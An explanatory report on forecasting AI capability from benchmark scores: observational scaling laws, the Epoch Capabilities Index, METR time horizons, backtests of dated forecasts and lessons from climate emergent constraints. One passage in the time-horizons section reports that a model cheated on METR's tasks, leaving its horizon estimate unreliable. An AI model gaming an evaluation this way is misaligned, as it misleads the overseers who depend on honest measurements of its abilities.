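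According to Ruan and colleagues, Ilić (2023) found that one factor explained 85% of performance on two public leaderboards. Burnell and colleagues (2023) needed three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, to explain 82% of the variation. They analysed only 29 language models, and Kearns notes that their statistical fit fell below the usual standard in social science. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models, after removing near-duplicates from a pool of 3,862. They could not get an acceptable fit when they grouped the benchmarks by a theory of human cognitive abilities, and ended up with a general factor that explained 66% of the variance.

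These percentages depend on which models are in the sample. If they range from 70 million parameters to 180 billion, a large general factor is almost guaranteed, because the biggest models beat the smallest at nearly everything. But the factor also appears among the strongest models alone. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) looked at frontier systems and found that the first dimension accounts for 79.4% of the variance. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covers far more tests and reports that 131 of 133 benchmarks correlate positively with general capability.

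The variation that the general factor doesn't explain is smaller and less stable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single capability number predicts most scores well, but cites an analysis by Burnham that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness". Models high on this dimension are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

### Three equations

Ruan and colleagues connect compute, benchmark scores and harder tasks through a short list of capabilities, S. Let B_i be a language model's score on simple benchmark i, C its training compute, f its family, and Y its score on the harder task. Then

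benchmark equation: B_i ≈ γ_i · S

compute equation: S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f

task equation: logit(Y) ≈ β · S + α

(They use error rates where scores appear here, which only flips the signs.)

In the benchmark equation, each simple benchmark score is a weighted combination of the same few capabilities, and γ_i gives the weights for benchmark i. In the compute equation, capabilities increase linearly with the logarithm of compute. The slope θ_f and starting level ν_f are specific to each model family, so some training recipes produce more capability from the same compute.

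The task equation predicts the logit of a model's score Y, which is log(Y/(1 − Y)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Scores must stay between 0 and 1, but their logits can take any value, so a straight line in the logit is an S-shaped curve in the score.

Putting the compute equation into the task equation gives

logit(Y) ≈ (β · θ_f) log C + (β · ν_f + α)

which is an ordinary scaling law with its own slope and intercept for each family. The observational law therefore agrees with the familiar one inside a family and explains why the curves of different families don't line up.

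The method depends on the assumption that a model's family affects only the equation relating compute to capabilities. A developer's recipe may change how much capability a given amount of compute produces, but the same capabilities must predict the same performance on the harder task in every family. A developer's language models will sit above the curve if it trains them specifically for the harder task, and below it if their training data contains the answers to the simple benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues note that their approach does not account for leaked answers.

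### Fitting the law

The data are a table with a row for each of the 77 language models and a column for each of eight benchmarks. All 77 are base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns them into assistants. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, truthfulness, programming, and working out what pronouns refer to in several languages.

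The fit begins with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most across the language models, then the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. These components are the capabilities, S. The first is close to a weighted average of all the benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. Together the three account for about 97% of the variation, and Ruan and colleagues drop the rest.

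Next they fit the task equation by least squares, using language models whose score on the harder task is known. They also allow the curve to span slightly less than the full range from 0 to 1, though most fits use the full range. Each task therefore has at most five fitted numbers: three weights, an intercept and the span.

The last step only changes the units. A capability score of 1.3 means little to anyone, so they convert it into the compute that the Llama 2 recipe would have needed to do as well. If P = β · S + α is the predicted logit, and P = w log C + b is the line through the Llama 2 family, then

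log(equivalent compute) = (P − b)/w

A language model with an efficient recipe gets a higher equivalent compute than it really used.

The steps from benchmark scores to P are all linear, so the law reduces to a weighted sum of scores. For two-digit multiplication, the published weights give Llama 2 7B a total of −0.27, which corresponds to a predicted score of 43%. Llama 2 70B has a total of 2.01, which corresponds to 88%.

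The individual weights are harder to interpret. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the largest weight falls on the multilingual pronoun test. One extra percentage point on that test raises the predicted odds of a correct subtraction by about 40%, though there is no obvious reason that skill with pronouns would help with subtraction. When benchmarks are this closely correlated, weight can shift from one to another with little effect on the predictions, so the weighted total may be reliable even if the individual weights are not.

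### Testing on stronger language models

Ruan and colleagues fitted each law to weak language models and used it to predict the performance of strong ones. They split the models at the training compute of Llama 2 7B, which left 47 for fitting and 30 for testing. They compared the predictions with those from curves that used training compute or parameter count instead of capabilities.

This test is easier than it sounds, partly because 17 of the 30 stronger language models had a smaller model from the same family among the 47, so some of the predictions were for larger versions of familiar models. The choice of three components also depended partly on the results, since one reason for it was that three gave the best predictions in most experiments.

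To guard against such choices, they published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them four months later. By September, developers had released 20 more language models suitable for the test, including Llama 3.1 405B, which is far larger than any model used to fit the formulas. The formulas extrapolated accurately on the main tasks and predicted performance better than compute did, but they were somewhat off for school mathematics problems without step-by-step reasoning. This is good evidence because nobody could have tuned the formulas to language models that didn't exist yet. However, the test covers only four months of releases, and the formulas needed each new model's benchmark scores as inputs.

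### "Emergent abilities"

Researchers call an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted its sudden appearance by extrapolating from smaller language models. The term became common after a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. Kearns gives the example of modular arithmetic, where accuracy stayed near chance until training compute passed about 10²² operations and then rose suddenly. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, tests of current models would give little warning of them.

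Some researchers think the sudden jumps in test scores come from how the tests are scored. Suppose a language model gets credit only if all four digits of an answer are right, and it gets each digit right independently. When its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 90%, its score rises from 6% to 66%, so steady progress on digits looks like a sudden jump.

Ruan and colleagues stress a simpler cause, which is too little data. With five language models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, even a smooth S-curve can look like a step. They studied four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. When they plotted performance against capability for dozens of language models, all four tasks followed smooth curves. The fitted laws also predicted where performance would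 rise sharply, in some cases from language models that scored only slightly above chance. Using training compute instead of capability gave much worse fits to the weaker language models and much worse predictions for the stronger ones.

For the two arithmetic tasks, the original dividing line left too many near-perfect scores in the fitting set, so the researchers lowered it to a quarter of the compute. They also removed the school mathematics benchmark from X because it tests nearly the same skill as the arithmetic tasks. Both changes made forecasting harder, so the success is more impressive. When the task was converting text into phonetic symbols, the forecast was roughly right about the rise but wrong about the shape of the curve, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks tests anything similar.

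All of these abilities were already known when the tests began. The results are enough to refute the claim that such jumps are unpredictable in principle, but an evaluator worried about an ability that no language model has yet shown has no scores for Y to fit.

### Agents

The agent test is the most relevant to forecasts of AI capability, but it has the least data. Ruan and colleagues used two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, which include operating a computer and shopping on a website. They held out the top tenth of the language models on each, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard.

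All three predictions were close, even though the held-out systems scored more than ten percentage points higher than those used for fitting. But three predictions is a very small sample, and two of them were for GPT-4. The two collections together had 27 language models, and each law had up to five fitted parameters. When the researchers held out a fifth of the AgentBench results instead of a tenth, the law somewhat underestimated the strongest systems but still got the trend right.

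The measurements of X were also less uniform here. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the internals of their language models, so most of the simple scores for GPT-4 and Claude came from the companies' own documents. This secrecy is also a reason to use the method. Nobody outside the companies knew how much compute GPT-4 had taken, so outsiders couldn't fit a compute-based law.

The fitted weights favored programming skill on both collections, and Ruan and colleagues take this as a sign that programming drives agent performance. Their interpretation is plausible, but the pronoun weight in the subtraction formula is a reason not to rely on it.

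### Chain-of-thought

Chain-of-thought prompting has a language model write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers had suspected that it helps only large models, so Ruan and colleagues fitted one law to scores on school mathematics problems without chain-of-thought prompting and another to scores with it. They fitted a third for self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer. The table shows what their published formulas predict.

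| Capability level | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | With self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 17% | 18% |
| Llama 2 70B | 17% | 61% | 66% |
| Ten times the compute of Llama 2 70B | 38% | 92% | 95% |

The fit used only language models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, so the lower rows are mostly extrapolation. A researcher with access only to small models would see a gain of about 11 percentage points from chain-of-thought and could predict from the slopes that the gain would grow to more than 40 points. Self-consistency adds much less at every level.

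Training compute did predict scores reasonably well on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, probably because averaging over many tasks cancels out the peculiarities of each. Capabilities still predicted scores better for the Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic text and score unusually high for their compute.

Applying the method to a new technique doesn't require all 47 language models. Ruan and colleagues reproduced the curves with only 12 when they chose model families that covered the range of capabilities well. Random selections did much worse, even with 16 or more models.

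### Language models that do not exist yet

A developer deciding whether to train a larger language model has no benchmark scores for it, so the task equation has no input. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, designed a law for this situation. It replaces compute with parameter count s and the amount of training text t, and gives each skill k the form

skill_k = a_k,f + b_k1 log s + b_k2 log t + b_k3 (log s)(log t)

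Families share the same slopes and differ only in the intercept a_k,f, so one small language model from a new family is enough to place that family on the curve. With three skills, 12 benchmarks and 30 families, the law has 159 numbers to fit. Fitting a separate compute curve for each benchmark, with an intercept for each family, would take 396 numbers.

In the main test, Maia Polo and colleagues included only the smallest model of a family when fitting the law, then predicted the performance of the larger ones. The law often beat the alternatives, including an adaptation of the principal-component method. They also predicted the skills of Llama 3 70B from the smaller Llama 3 models, then used those predicted skills to predict its score on a programming test with decent accuracy. For agent tasks, they had to drop the family intercepts to avoid overfitting, so the shortage of agent data was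 a problem here as well.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 285 language models and added prediction intervals. Nearly all the actual scores in its tests fell within the 95% intervals. But the fitting data included smaller models from the same family for every test case, so the result is weak evidence of how well the intervals would work for a new model with an unfamiliar training recipe. Most of the intervals' width came from variation that the scaling law cannot explain, and only a little from uncertainty about its fitted parameters, so adding more language models of the same kind would not narrow the intervals much.

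The general factor is much more stable across analyses than the skills that researchers extract from the remaining variation. Maia Polo and colleagues found three skills and reported that reasoning, which included mathematics, depends mainly on parameter count and only slightly on the amount of training text. Cai and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers and used much of the same data, found four skills and reported that mathematics depends more on training text than on size. The results differ partly because the later analysis separates mathematics from logical puzzles, which do depend more on size. Still, the two papers imply opposite strategies for a developer who wants better mathematics.

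### Is the general factor only size?

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns argues that the capabilities in observational scaling laws lack construct validity because the leading component is mostly a proxy for the language model's size. Kearns also criticizes principal component analysis for treating all variation in scores as capability. If a language model loses points on one benchmark because of an odd answer format, the analysis treats that loss as a difference in capability.

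The proposed replacement, the structured capabilities model, makes each capability depend on the logarithm of parameter count and gives every benchmark its own error term. Kearns fitted it to the results of 4,395 language models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard and compared it with ordinary factor analysis and observational scaling laws.

Ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, this factor split into two large factors, which explained 41% and 36%, and a smaller one, which explained 14%. Kearns concludes that including size shows that the general factor is an illusion.

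The results don't support that conclusion. Unlike ordinary factor analysis, the structured model both includes size and converts scores to logits. Kearns also fitted a version that used logits but left out size, and it gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Converting to logits therefore broke up the general factor, and adding size made little difference. Even the effect of the conversion may be specific to these data, because in *One Capability or Many?* the same kind of conversion increased the general factor's share.

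Size also accounted for less than half of the variation in Kearns's dominant factor. That isn't surprising, because parameter count leaves out the training data. Llama 3 8B scores slightly higher on MMLU than the original Llama 65B, which has eight times as many parameters but was trained on less than a tenth as much text. The general factor is related to scale, but if it were only scale, replacing it with parameter count should not make predictions worse. Kearns tested this too.

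In that test, Kearns hid one of the 19 parts at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted the relationship between those capabilities and scores on the hidden part using the lowest-scoring 80% of language models, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error, in logits, was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the observational law and 3.56 for parameter count alone. The structured model's advantage over the observational law was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). It had the lower error on 12 of the 19 parts, but a result at least that good would occur nearly one time in five if either were equally likely to do better on each part. About 70% of the gap came from one part, which tested ordering events in time.

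The observational law's advantage over parameter count is much more convincing. It had the lower error on all 19 parts, and its typical error (the square root of the average) was about a third smaller. This result supports Ruan and colleagues' central claim, and it comes from different data and a researcher who set out to criticize their method.

### How close is this to an emergent constraint?

The compute equation is an ordinary scaling law. The task equation is what climate scientists would call an emergent relationship, where X is a language model's simple scores and Y is its score on the harder task.

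Hall and Qu chose the spring darkening of snow-covered land as X because the same physical process would operate under long-term warming. Observational scaling laws instead build X by applying principal component analysis to whichever benchmarks are available, without using Y, and then fit a mixture of the components to each task. This method is easy to apply to almost anything, but it gives no reason why the link should hold beyond the language models studied.

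Observational laws usually extrapolate to stronger language models, so their predictions depend on the assumed shape of the curve. A logistic curve is a reasonable default, but it isn't always right. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns the curve's shape from earlier training runs instead of assuming one. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws. Unlike observational laws, those logistic laws predict from loss rather than benchmark scores, but they assume the same shape.

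The relationship can also shift over time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest scores that developers typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted these limits to earlier language models and checked them on later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models within the limit was less than two percentage points from the expected share. In mathematics the limit kept rising, so a limit fitted to earlier models would have been too low for later ones. The study related scores to compute, so better training methods might explain the shift without any change in the link between capabilities and task performance.

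To predict the capabilities of language models that aren't finished, a forecaster has to return to the compute equation, which requires the slope and starting level of a family that may not exist yet. Sloth can estimate the starting level once a developer has released one small model from the family, but a recipe that nobody has tried has no models to measure.

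## Have dated forecasts built this way come true?

To get a dated forecast from an observational scaling law, a forecaster first extrapolates the general capability of the best language models, then converts it into a score on the task of interest.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used this two-step method to predict agents' scores almost a year ahead. They worked with Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, and published the paper in February 2025, so its forecasts can now be checked. They forecast the frontier, the best score any language model has reached by a given date, because the strongest systems are the most likely to bring new risks.

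### Six routes to a score

Pimpale and colleagues used six methods to predict benchmark scores. Each started from either a language model's release date or its training compute, then predicted scores directly or through one of two measures of general capability. One measure was the first principal component of benchmark scores, the same general factor that Ruan and colleagues used. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website that calculates chess-style ratings from people's votes on which of two language models gave the better answer.

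With release date as the starting point, the two steps are

capability = c · date + d

logit(score) = e · capability + f

The first equation was fitted only to frontier language models and the second to all the language models, on the assumption that the strongest systems follow the same curve as the rest.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives an S-curve in the release date, which is also what the direct method fits. The capability measure therefore doesn't change the shape of the forecast, but it brings in more data than the handful of frontier systems the direct method uses.

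Pimpale and colleagues compared the methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They split the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for frontier language models, where 0.10 is ten percentage points.

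| Capability measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

When forecasts started from release date, using Elo cut the error by about a quarter and using the principal component cut it by about a third. When they started from compute, the principal component helped slightly and Elo made the forecast much worse. This inconsistency is a reason to be cautious about the gains, as is the small number of frontier models in each test group. Some of the test windows were also only two months long, which makes them a weak test of a method meant to forecast a year ahead.

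For the real forecast, Pimpale and colleagues chose release date and Elo, the second-best combination, because developers no longer disclose training compute for most frontier systems and some of those systems lacked the benchmark scores needed for the principal component.

### The forecasts for January 2026

An agent is a language model plus software, often called a scaffold, that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, with a simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues, who built the simple scaffold, therefore made separate forecasts for agents with simple scaffolds and for the best public agents.

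| Benchmark | Agent | Forecast for January 2026 | Date for 90% (RE-Bench: expert level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | simple | 54% | January 2028 |
| SWE-bench Verified | best public | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | simple | 55% | June 2027 |
| Cybench | best public | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | METR's, little tuned | 0.73 | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

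The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The RE-Bench interval spans almost eight years, so it would be hard for that forecast to fail.

The forecast for the best public agents on SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high. In August 2025 the forum commenter tdko put the record at about 75%, when the forecast curve was at roughly 80%. The scenario *AI 2027* had predicted 85% by the end of that month. By January 2026 the best standard result was about 81%, which Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5. That was about six points below the forecast of 87%.

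The forecast for simple agents was far too low. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 74% of tasks on the SWE-bench project's own leaderboard for a minimal agent, which gives the language model little more than a command line. The forecast was 54%. The set-ups aren't identical, but that doesn't explain a 20-point gap. Pimpale and colleagues had expected scaffolding to add 33 points in January 2026, but it added about 7. The likely reason is that developers had begun training language models to reason at length and use tools, so the models needed less help from the software around them. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts ignored this change and might be too conservative.

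In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified no longer usefully measured frontier systems. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because language models often failed them, and found that about 60% had tests that reject correct solutions. Those flawed problems make up roughly 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved everything else would score about 84%. The forecast of 87% may have been out of reach for any system that hadn't memorized answers. OpenAI also found that language models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Because these flaws push scores in opposite directions, the six-point miss is weak evidence about the forecasting method. Assuming a ceiling of 100% for the S-curve was a mistake about the test, and more data on general capability would not have corrected it.

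The other forecasts are harder to score. On Cybench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about three-quarters of the challenges in September 2025 when Anthropic allowed it ten attempts at each. That suggests the forecast of 66% was too low, although ten attempts give a model more chances than one. METR now includes RE-Bench's tasks in a larger suite and reports the result as a length of time, which can't be compared with the forecast score of 0.73.

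### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Chatbot Arena ratings depend on which language models are in the pool, and a principal component of benchmark scores stops being informative once the benchmarks are too easy. Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to stay useful for longer. It draws on 41 benchmarks, and a language model needs results on only four of them to get a score.

The index gives each language model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, linked by

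expected score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function. A language model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means that the benchmark separates language models within a narrow range of ability. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together, which lets it compare systems that never had a useful test in common. In Epoch AI's data, for instance, LLaMA-65B scored 54% on a set of school mathematics problems and GPT-4 scored 92%. GPT-4 scored only 1% on a set of competition problems, where GPT-5 scored 91%. The first test shows how far GPT-4 is above LLaMA, and the second how far GPT-5 is above GPT-4.

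Epoch AI defines the scale arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8.

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that. Extending the older line from that month would have given a forecast of about 144 for June 2026, almost 19 points below the actual score. The newer line has been tested only briefly. Epoch AI fitted it to record-setting systems released up to June 2026. By mid-August the line had reached 164.5 while the record was still 162.5, a 2-point miss that falls within the 90% interval. The line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with an interval of 166 to 176.

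### Time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a language model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon refers to the experts' working time, and the model usually finishes much faster.

To estimate a horizon, METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Individual tasks vary a lot around this curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results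 on the rest.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's horizons as of October 2026: 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Requiring an 80% success rate shortens the Mythos horizon to 3.1 hours. On METR's current fit, horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023.

These measurements became less reliable as the horizons grew. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so one or two results can move the estimate for a strong system by many hours. Cheating makes the estimates even less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

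In November 2026, METR released an updated suite with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. AI did much worse on the update's tasks that are hard to check automatically. When METR asked language models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). So time-horizon forecasts apply mainly to tasks with clear success criteria.

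The accuracy of time-horizon forecasts has depended on which past trend the forecaster extended. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the figure because progress might have sped up. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called these forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). If a work week is 40 hours, the November result was already at the 80th percentile. Doubling Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours every 129 days gives about 35 hours after a year, which is much closer to the November result, although METR fitted that rate partly to language models released in 2026.

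### The problem of units

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon show much the same trend, though progress looks linear on the first and exponential on the second because their scales differ. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure.

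*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no axis is the right one. To say that progress is linear or accelerating, we need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature. Epoch AI says its index is such a scale, and a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. Lewis replies that the spacing comes from the choice of the logistic function. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fits the benchmark data about as well (the R² values are 0.868 and 0.864), so the data can't settle which spacing is correct.

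The benchmarks also change along with the language models. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many of them test the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that reasoning models are good at. This might explain part of the 90% acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024. METR's data show a 40% acceleration in October 2024, but this may not be independent confirmation, because METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones that probably separate language models more sharply. Lewis calls the evidence for the benchmark explanation far from conclusive, and it is equally consistent with a real acceleration.

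The natural reply is to measure capability in an existing unit, such as time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon as a way to express AI capabilities in human terms. An hour is the same length anywhere on the scale, zero hours means no time at all, and employers pay for labor by the hour. A system that can do tasks twice as long might reasonably count as twice as useful.

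Equal steps in hours don't seem to be equal steps in capability. Opus 4.6's horizon is about seven hours longer than Opus 4.5's. Lewis points out that if hours measured capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids this result but means giving up the claim that an hour is the natural unit. Even equal ratios of time aren't equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

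The length of a task also depends on who does it. Lewis cites a METR comparison in which METR's own engineers finished tasks from their codebase about ten times as fast as outside contractors. Usefulness also doesn't follow directly from task length. While horizons grew from about one hour to about five, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software developers' speed, which carry many caveats, went from a 20% slowdown to a 20% gain.

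This problem affects the two steps of a forecast differently. Predicting one score from another requires only a stable relationship between them. Stretching part of the X axis would change the shape of the curve, but a flexible curve fitted to the stretched data would make the same predictions within the range of the data. Predicting a date requires assuming that X will keep rising in a straight line, and a straight trend would bend if part of the scale were stretched. ECI has risen linearly since 2024, which is useful, but the only reason to expect this to continue is that it has held so far.

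### Does the cross-model step beat a plain trend?

According to Aigazine, in December 2025 Epoch AI used the relationship between its index and language models' time horizons (R² = 0.92) to predict horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's current values are 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, so those two predictions were too low by 41% and 47%.

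A plain time trend would have predicted better than the benchmark index. The table compares the two methods on five later language models, starting from GPT-5, which has an index of 150 and a horizon of 2.3 hours. The index column uses each model's score and the rule that the horizon doubles with every 5 points. The date column uses no benchmarks and doubles the horizon every 129 days.

| Language model | ECI | Predicted from index | Predicted from date | Measured (95% interval) |
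|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 2.3 h | 4.1 h | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 3.6 h | 4.5 h | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 4.6 h | 6.1 h | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 4.3 h | 6.5 h | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 5.6 h | 7.1 h | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) |

Predictions from the index typically miss by a factor of about 1.9, and predictions from the date by about 1.4. This comparison favors the date trend, because METR's 129-day doubling time already reflects some of these systems. With METR's original estimate of seven months, the date trend misses by a factor of about 1.8, roughly the same as the index. METR measured GPT-5 on an older set of tasks, which may have shifted every prediction in the same direction. Even so, the index predictions were no more accurate than the date predictions, although they used each system's actual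 benchmark results.

Its R² of 0.92 comes from a much wider range of language models, where almost any measure of capability would separate the weak from the strong. Among these five, the correlation between the index and the logarithm of the horizon is only about 0.43, which removes about 10% of the uncertainty by the formula for emergent constraints. Five systems with such wide error bars can't give a reliable correlation, but evaluators want to tell apart frontier systems like these, released within a few months of one another.

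The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues is better evidence for the cross-model step, since adding a capability measure to release dates reduced the error. The benefit probably depends on how much data the target benchmark has. For a new benchmark with results from only a few frontier systems, older and weaker language models help determine the shape of the curve. METR's time horizon already has a long record, so other benchmarks can add less.

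## How many strong correlations would appear by chance?

Across five language models, unrelated quantities often correlate strongly by chance. Two sets of five random numbers have about a 19% chance of a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative. Strong chance correlations become rarer as the number of models grows, but they become likely again when a researcher searches many quantities for the ones that correlate best.

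Williamson and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary climate models that output only random numbers. Each model has 100 variables, which form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. The variables are unrelated, so any strong correlation between them is a coincidence. The table gives the expected number of strong correlations, calculated with the standard formula for independent variables that follow bell curves.

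| Number of models | Chance that an unrelated pair correlates beyond ±0.7 | Expected number among 4,950 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 930 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 120 |
| 20 | 0.0006 | 3 |
| 30 | 0.000017 | 0.08 |

A researcher can limit false alarms by requiring a stronger correlation. To keep the chance of one or more among the 4,950 pairs at 5%, the threshold must be about 0.96 with ten models and about 0.71 with 30.

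Thirty models may still be too few, because real climate models output far more than 100 variables. *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?* (Williamson and Sansom, 2019) gave 43 imaginary models 10,000 random outputs each. Among the about 50 million pairs of outputs, the strongest correlation was usually between 0.7 and 0.85.

### A search through 41,741 quantities

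Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014) ran such a search on real climate models in *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*. Data mining here means using a computer to look for correlations without a hypothesis about where they should be. The researchers calculated 41,741 present-day quantities for each of 28 CMIP5 models: the average, year-to-year variation and seasonal swing of 48 variables, for different latitudes, seasons and heights. They then correlated each quantity with equilibrium climate sensitivity.

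They started with a simple test, which they present as naive. They counted the correlations stronger than 0.7, then replaced the 28 climate sensitivities with random numbers and counted again, 1,000 times. The original count was higher than 95% of the random counts, so at least some of the correlations seemed to be real.

They randomized the sensitivities but not the 41,741 quantities, because those quantities are correlated with one another. If random sensitivities happen to correlate with temperature high in the tropical atmosphere, they also correlate with the many quantities that depend on it, and the number of strong correlations rises sharply. Randomizing the quantities would have removed the correlations among them and made large counts look rarer than they are.

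But the test still treated the 28 climate models as independent, although some were closely related. Related models tend to have similar values, so a quantity that matches one by chance is likely to match the others too. Caldwell and colleagues roughly estimated that the 28 models were equivalent to 24 independent ones. By the formula behind the table, 41,741 unrelated quantities would produce about 1.4 strong correlations on average with 28 independent models, and about 6 with 24.

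For the corrected test, the researchers replaced the related climate models with mutually uncorrelated combinations of them, and tried every reasonable number of independent models. The count of strong correlations never exceeded the 95th percentile for random data, so all 41,741 relationships could have arisen by chance.

Some of these strong correlations could still reflect real relationships. The test only compares their total number with the number expected by chance, so it could easily miss one real relationship among several accidental ones. Weak but real relationships are even harder to find because accidental ones vastly outnumber them. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that data mining is a good way to find candidates, which researchers should then test against the physics, and they published their list of strong correlations for that purpose. They think an ordinary significance test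 is enough when a physical explanation comes before the search, as it did for snow.

Few researchers would calculate 41,741 correlations for one paper, but a whole field can do so over the years. In *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025) warn that scientists who search long enough will eventually find strong correlations, and that in a system as interconnected as the climate, they will often be able to partly explain them. Failed attempts mostly go unpublished. One scientist told Williamson and Sansom by email that "nobody publishes an emergent constraint that doesn't correlate".

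### The choices open to an AI forecaster

A forecaster can run a large search without noticing. Suppose someone wants to predict scores on a new agent benchmark (Y) and has 40 older benchmarks that could serve as X. The analysis could use four defensible subsets of language models (all of them, only open ones, only reasoning models, only recent ones), three curve shapes, three cut-offs for excluding weak models and two scoring metrics. That makes 40 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 2,880 possible analyses. If each includes ten language models and none of the older benchmarks has any connection with Y, about 70 analyses will still give a correlation beyond 0.7.

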